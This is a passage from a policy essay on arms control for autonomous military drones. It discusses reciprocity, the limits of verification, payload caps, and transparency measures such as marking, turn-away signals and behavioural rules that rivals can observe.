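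Fear that the other side will respond in kind may restrain governments more than inspections do. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which James Morrow found that compliance with the laws of war depended mainly on reciprocity. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same. This gives each side a reason to comply, but it is dangerous when the first violation is an accident. If a crew loads an illegal warhead onto a naval drone by mistake, the rival country may decide that the payload cap no longer applies. The two sides would need something like the SALT II commission, where one could explain a violation before the other responded.

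Formal verification does not guarantee success either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none ever has. The threat of one may still deter some cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it in 1972. It could hide this work in laboratories that looked civilian, and a state could similarly hide autonomous targeting in software that looks like navigation.

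How much verification a payload cap needs depends on its purpose. A hidden force of heavy autonomous weapons could defeat a cap meant to protect a country from surprise attack, but a cap meant to make accidents less dangerous helps even if compliance is partial. In the earlier example, a cap prevented about 62 per cent of accidental wars by making each mistake less likely to lead to one. If 5 per cent of the weapons exceeded the cap, it would still prevent about 59 per cent, provided that the heavy weapons were no more likely to make mistakes than the others.

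### Measures that need little verification

In *Arms Control Tomorrow*, Bugos (2023) lists steps that governments could take within about five years, such as hotlines, exchanges of information, observers at exercises, and promises by one country that others may copy. In April 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and by early 2023 seven other countries had made the same promise. Checking these promises doesn't require inspectors, because other countries can track the debris from such a test. A promise about autonomous weapons would be easiest to trust if violations were similarly visible.

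Some payload and transparency measures come close to meeting that standard:

| Measure | How a rival could check it | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit on all armed drones and boats near the rival's warships in peacetime | Photographs and radar | A heavy warhead in a small craft |
| Heavy warheads kept in depots away from patrol drones | Satellites and occasional visits | An undeclared stock |
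| Patrol areas and visible markings | Its own patrols | Unmarked craft elsewhere |
| Drones that turn away at an agreed signal | Sending the signal | Whether they would obey in a crisis |
| Telephone number for the unit in charge | Calling it | Whether anyone would answer in a crisis |
| Date of each software update | Partly, from changes in behaviour | What the update changed |

The size limit would have to include piloted craft, or the navies would again argue about which drones were autonomous. A size limit would be weaker than a true payload cap, but a small boat cannot carry a very large warhead.

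States can check compliance with rules on behaviour without knowing how the software works. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous boats should act near other ships, which each navy could program in its own way. A rival would see on every patrol whether the boats kept their distance. A software update could change their behaviour overnight, but the rival would notice at the next encounter. That might be too late if the first sign were an attack, so these rules protect better against careless design than against deliberate cheating.

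Reports on tests are harder to check. If a navy says that its drone made five errors in 2,000 trials, a rival cannot independently confirm either number. But the drone's later behaviour would gradually provide evidence. If the navy had warned that flares could cause errors, and the near misses over several years all involved flares, the rival would have some reason to believe its next warning. Repeated near misses from a cause the navy had never mentioned would suggest that it had hidden a fault or had not known about it, and the rival's crews should keep their distance in either case.
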